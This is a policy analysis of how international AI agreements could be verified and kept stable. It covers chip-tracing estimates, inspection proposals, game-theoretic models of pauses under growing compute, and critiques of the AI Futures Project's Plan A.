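Most studies conclude that verification is feasible if governments grant enough access. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement very soon if they had to. Most of the methods they examine require years of research, but physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable approaches but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

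AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further and argues that no new technology is needed. Inspectors from each country would work inside the other's AI companies, with access to the data centres, internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. They would find hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales with the compute that companies declare.

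This proposal is convincing for companies that the inspectors can enter, but it would reveal many trade secrets. The article argues that rivals can steal most of them anyway, which may not reassure governments. The proposal relies on the same sales records and satellite images as the other proposals to find chips outside those companies, so hidden stocks remain a problem.

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most of these chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Each country would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other could audit. The technology to monitor those sites would take one or two years to prepare.

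The remaining 1.5% of the more than 15 million H100-equivalents in the world in early 2026 would be about 225,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect public research to leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for after further tracing. Governments could probably reduce that number considerably, because they have legal powers and intelligence services that researchers lack. But tracing a chip to its owner doesn't show which building it is in. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated in 2025 that its public sources covered only 10 to 20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity, and Epoch AI's newer survey of data centres covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

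The estimate looks more plausible for the United States than for China. Smuggled chips, about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, have false or missing sales records. If they are still a third when a treaty begins, investigators would have to find more than 95% of them to reach 98.5% overall, even if they missed no other chips. Beijing could make this possible by searching Chinese data centres itself, but the estimate would then depend on the honesty of the government under inspection. By 2029, when Plan A's agreement begins, smuggled chips may be a much smaller share.

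Friedman objects to calling the plan "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the other's starting declaration, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and believe that the inspections weren't a cover for espionage. He also points out that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, although the scenario reaches almost complete accounting in about three years. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its model of secret projects a best guess, with "substantial uncertainty" and different intuitions among team members.

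Intelligence agencies and inspectors should therefore treat the 98.5% figure as a target and start testing it before any treaty takes effect. They could begin with chip factories and data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents, where the evidence is strongest, and leave smaller sites for later. The 1963 nuclear test ban was a similar compromise. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed underground tests because the parties couldn't reliably detect them.

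## What growing compute does to an agreement's stability

Catching a violation only helps if the other side still has time to respond, and rising compute shortens that time. Suppose a treaty holds back AI capabilities but lets the leader's compute stock grow by 50% a year. A forbidden training run that takes 100 days on the leader's original 100 units would take only 13 days on the 759 units it has after five years. This is the main argument for a fixed ceiling over any growth limit, because a ceiling also limits how fast a party could advance if it broke the agreement.

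### A pause in which compute keeps doubling

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this argument into a model of a treaty that limits capability but not compute. Two countries agree to stop improving their best AI systems but keep building data centres, and their compute doubles every six months.

More compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally. Gan assumes that a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles once a year. One country, the follower, starts six months behind the other. Its progress each month is

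own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. In Gan's baseline, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month (δ) and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it as the gap closes, and has to rely on its own slower research. For a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed a, starting from a gap G, the catch-up time is

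T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

In the full model, where research speeds up, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. So if the follower secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, the leader has 12 months to find out and restart before it loses its lead.

Even if both countries comply, growing compute shortens the time a follower would need to catch up after breaking the agreement. After two years, their capabilities haven't changed, but each has 16 times the compute and four times the research capacity. A follower that breaks the agreement at that point catches up in 5.74 months.

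### When monitoring is worth its cost

Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter a secret advance. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances without a response gets 3.2, and the one that kept waiting gets 0.6. These payoffs combine the chance of a catastrophe, the value of surviving, the value of controlling the future and the costs. In a mutual pause, for example, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, survival is worth 1, each country expects half of a control prize worth 4, and pausing costs 0.2:

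(1 − 0.1) × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5

Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. Over a window of w months, the chance of missing it is e^(−mw). A country that gets caught ends up in a race, with a payoff of 1.0. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, or m ≥ 0.383 / w

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will accept monitoring that costs more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. So m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

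| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Until month 18.9, each government does better by cooperating than by racing. At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each government would get a higher payoff from a race (1.0) than from cooperating and paying for the monitoring.

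If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation fails from the first day. If restarting takes two months, cooperation lasts until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If the countries also commit to the same verified safety research, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5.

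### How firm the dates are

The dates are much less reliable than the direction of change, because most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to a cheating leader.

The test for deterrence is also lenient: with just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, m would have to be about 0.19, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. A government that wants to be fairly sure of catching a violation would therefore need far cheaper monitoring than the baseline assumes.

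The dates also change considerably with the assumed risk. The payoffs use a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the model's simulation of a race gives 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, starting once safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible. In a version with much lower risk, cooperation lasts only 0.1 months, because avoiding a race is worth less.

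Gan reports that if compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. The paper gives no date for slower growth, but its equations imply a later one. A later breakout is faster only because the follower's research capacity has grown by then. If compute took 12 months to double, the follower would not reach its baseline month-18.9 capacity until month 37.8, and its capacity would also grow more slowly during the breakout. Cooperation would therefore last beyond month 37.8 in a long enough pause. With a growth limit of 50% a year, it would last more than five years.

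These estimates keep the follower's initial research speed unchanged. If Gan refitted the model so that catch-up still took 12 months at the start, slower growth would extend cooperation by somewhat less.

If compute didn't grow at all, the window would stop shrinking. With Gan's baseline values, the constant-speed formula gives a window of about 15 months on every date. In practice, the window could still shrink if research methods improved during the pause, which the model assumes they don't.

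### Equality and stability

Helping the trailing power catch up in compute also lets it advance faster if it cheats. Gan considers a trailing power that is still six months behind in capability but has as much compute as the leader. If it cheats, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because it relies on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would accept in the baseline.

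If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough and an agreement could start. But Gan's equation for this case implies that cooperation would fail after about five months if compute kept doubling every six months. If compute instead stopped growing at parity, the window would stay at about 5.1 months and cooperation could continue. Cooperation at equal compute is therefore much easier to sustain under a fixed ceiling than with continued growth.

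When two countries have equally capable systems, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Stability then depends on how long a lead the cheater needs to gain a decisive advantage. If it needs a 12-month lead, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation never works.

Inequality can also make an agreement less stable. In the baseline, each country expects half the control prize in an open race. Cooperation would last 25.7 months if the leader expected 45%, but only 2.9 months if the leader expected 60%, because the trailing power would then gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. Gan doesn't connect these shares to compute. More compute for the trailing power would shorten the response window but could also make that country more willing to comply, and the model doesn't determine which effect would be larger.

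The trailing power also has to be willing to join an agreement. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject permanent second place. In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one person predicted that China would demand parity with American models, or at least the right to build up to it. Another thought China's leaders would settle for less, because without a deal they would lose the race. That argument will weaken if China's chipmakers meet their 2030 targets.

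Equality and stability conflict less than they seem to, because a country's breakout speed depends on its own compute, regardless of its rival's. Two countries with 100 units each would both break out more slowly than either a leader with 759 units or a trailing power with 152, the levels reached after five years of 50% annual growth. Negotiators can therefore give the trailing power parity without allowing a faster breakout than the leader could already achieve, but only if the leader's compute stops growing.

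### Plan A's growing stock of chips

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach. From about 2030, it would hold back new AI methods while companies kept adding compute under permits. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates while filling the city with dry wood.

In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030, for a total increase of about a hundredfold by 2033. Growth is much slower after 2034, but compute still rises another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 compute would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

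The uncertainty compounds with each tenfold increase in compute, so Larsen's range of 3.5 to 8 per increase gives a speed-up of anywhere from 150 to about 4,100 times by 2040. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take time regardless of compute. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, more chips won't produce it sooner. This makes it doubtful that an explosion would last less than a day, but it wouldn't prevent a considerable speed-up.

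Under the agreement, companies would have to publish new methods, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could immediately use its chips to apply every method the consortium had banned. As compute grew, more companies and countries would also have enough to start an intelligence explosion, so each would have more rivals to fear.

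Plan A relies on deterrence to stop either country from breaking the agreement. It would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's. Chips would also stop working without regular messages from the other side. Forethought doubts that governments could detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to. If the United States cheated, China would know that it would lose its own data centres by destroying American ones. The parties might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

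Carrying out the threat would also hurt China's position. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Each keeps a protected reserve, and the American one is ten times the size of China's. If both sides destroyed everything else, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth. It would therefore have a strong reason not to act on its threat. The threat in Gan's model is easier to believe, because a country that discovers cheating only has to restart its own research.

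Forethought also worries that if nobody carries out the threat, China would enter the race with much more compute relative to the United States than it has today, and with access to the same methods. Allowing China this relative gain might persuade it to sign, but would also make the United States more afraid of a collapse.

### Why Plan A's authors allow the growth

Plan A would let compute grow so that AI improves mainly through more compute. Secret projects could copy new methods, but they would have far fewer chips than legal projects. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of its authors compared a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents to a world total of 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of that total would be used for AI research, giving legal research 200 times as much compute as the secret project. If the world total were instead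 held at its early-2026 level of 15 million, it would be only 30 times the size of the secret project, so hidden chips would matter more.

More compute may also make AI easier to supervise, because developers can use large models that write out their reasoning in words instead of smaller ones that reason in internal codes people can't read. Forethought accepts this advantage but argues for improving methods first while banning new chips and chip factories. If this proved too dangerous, governments could allow more chips later. If they let compute grow first and then found their deterrent didn't work, they would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories.

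The reply from the Plan A team leaves the question open. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a rebuttal of a different critic, calls Davidson's criticism constructive. Larsen suggests working out a version of Plan A that holds back capabilities mainly by limiting compute, and says it would be easier to enforce. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a Plan A author also said that dismantling the chip supply chain might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips could then become a serious threat.

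Forethought's point about reversibility is the strongest argument for starting with a ceiling. The point about secret projects is a good reason not to set the ceiling too low, at least until inspectors have found most hidden chips.

### When a party withdraws

Open withdrawal differs from secret cheating because the other side can restart on the same day. The result then depends on how fast each country can go. Suppose an intelligence explosion would take 12 months on 100 units, and each tenfold increase in compute makes it six times faster, Larsen's central estimate. With S units it takes

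12 × (100 / S)^0.78 months

This ignores any steps that more compute can't shorten, and assumes that both countries use the same methods.

| Rule | Leader, year 5 | Trailing power, year 5 | Leader, year 10 | Trailing power, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 12 months | 42 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Equal ceiling of 456 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% for both | 2.5 | 8.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
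| 79 units a year each | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

If both powers' compute grows by the same percentage, the leader keeps five times as much as the trailing power, but the lead it would have in an open race falls from 30 months at signing to about six after five years and little more than one after ten. A leader that insisted on a constant ratio to protect its lead would therefore have less and less time to use it. If both powers add the same amount of compute, the lead also keeps getting shorter, but more slowly.

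The equal ceiling of 456 units isn't especially safe either, because it would produce a close race that both countries could finish in less than four months. But the danger would stop rising once they reached the ceiling, unless methods improved. An equal ceiling of 100 units would keep the time each country needs to finish at 12 months.

Review dates would make a growth limit safer if governments used them to stop further increases. Suppose the parties meet after two years of 50% annual growth, when the leader has 225 units of compute and the trailing power has 45. If they stop there, an explosion would take the leader 6.4 months and the trailing power 22. That is much better than letting growth continue, but the leader's time has already fallen by almost half from the original 12 months, and the parties could restore it only by removing chips.

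The default outcome when the parties disagree at a review matters more than how often they meet. If the limit keeps rising unless both governments vote to stop it, either one can keep it rising by refusing. If raising the limit requires both votes, the agreement becomes a fixed ceiling as soon as trust breaks down. The reviews could also update the inspections. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the window shrinks, or scheduling an earlier end to the pause.

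A trailing power would have good reason to distrust a rule that requires both governments' consent for every increase, because the leader could refuse every request and keep it permanently behind. The treaty could instead let the trailing power build up to the leader's present stock without consent, and require joint consent only for anything beyond that. Washington would then have the same objection it has to an equal ceiling.
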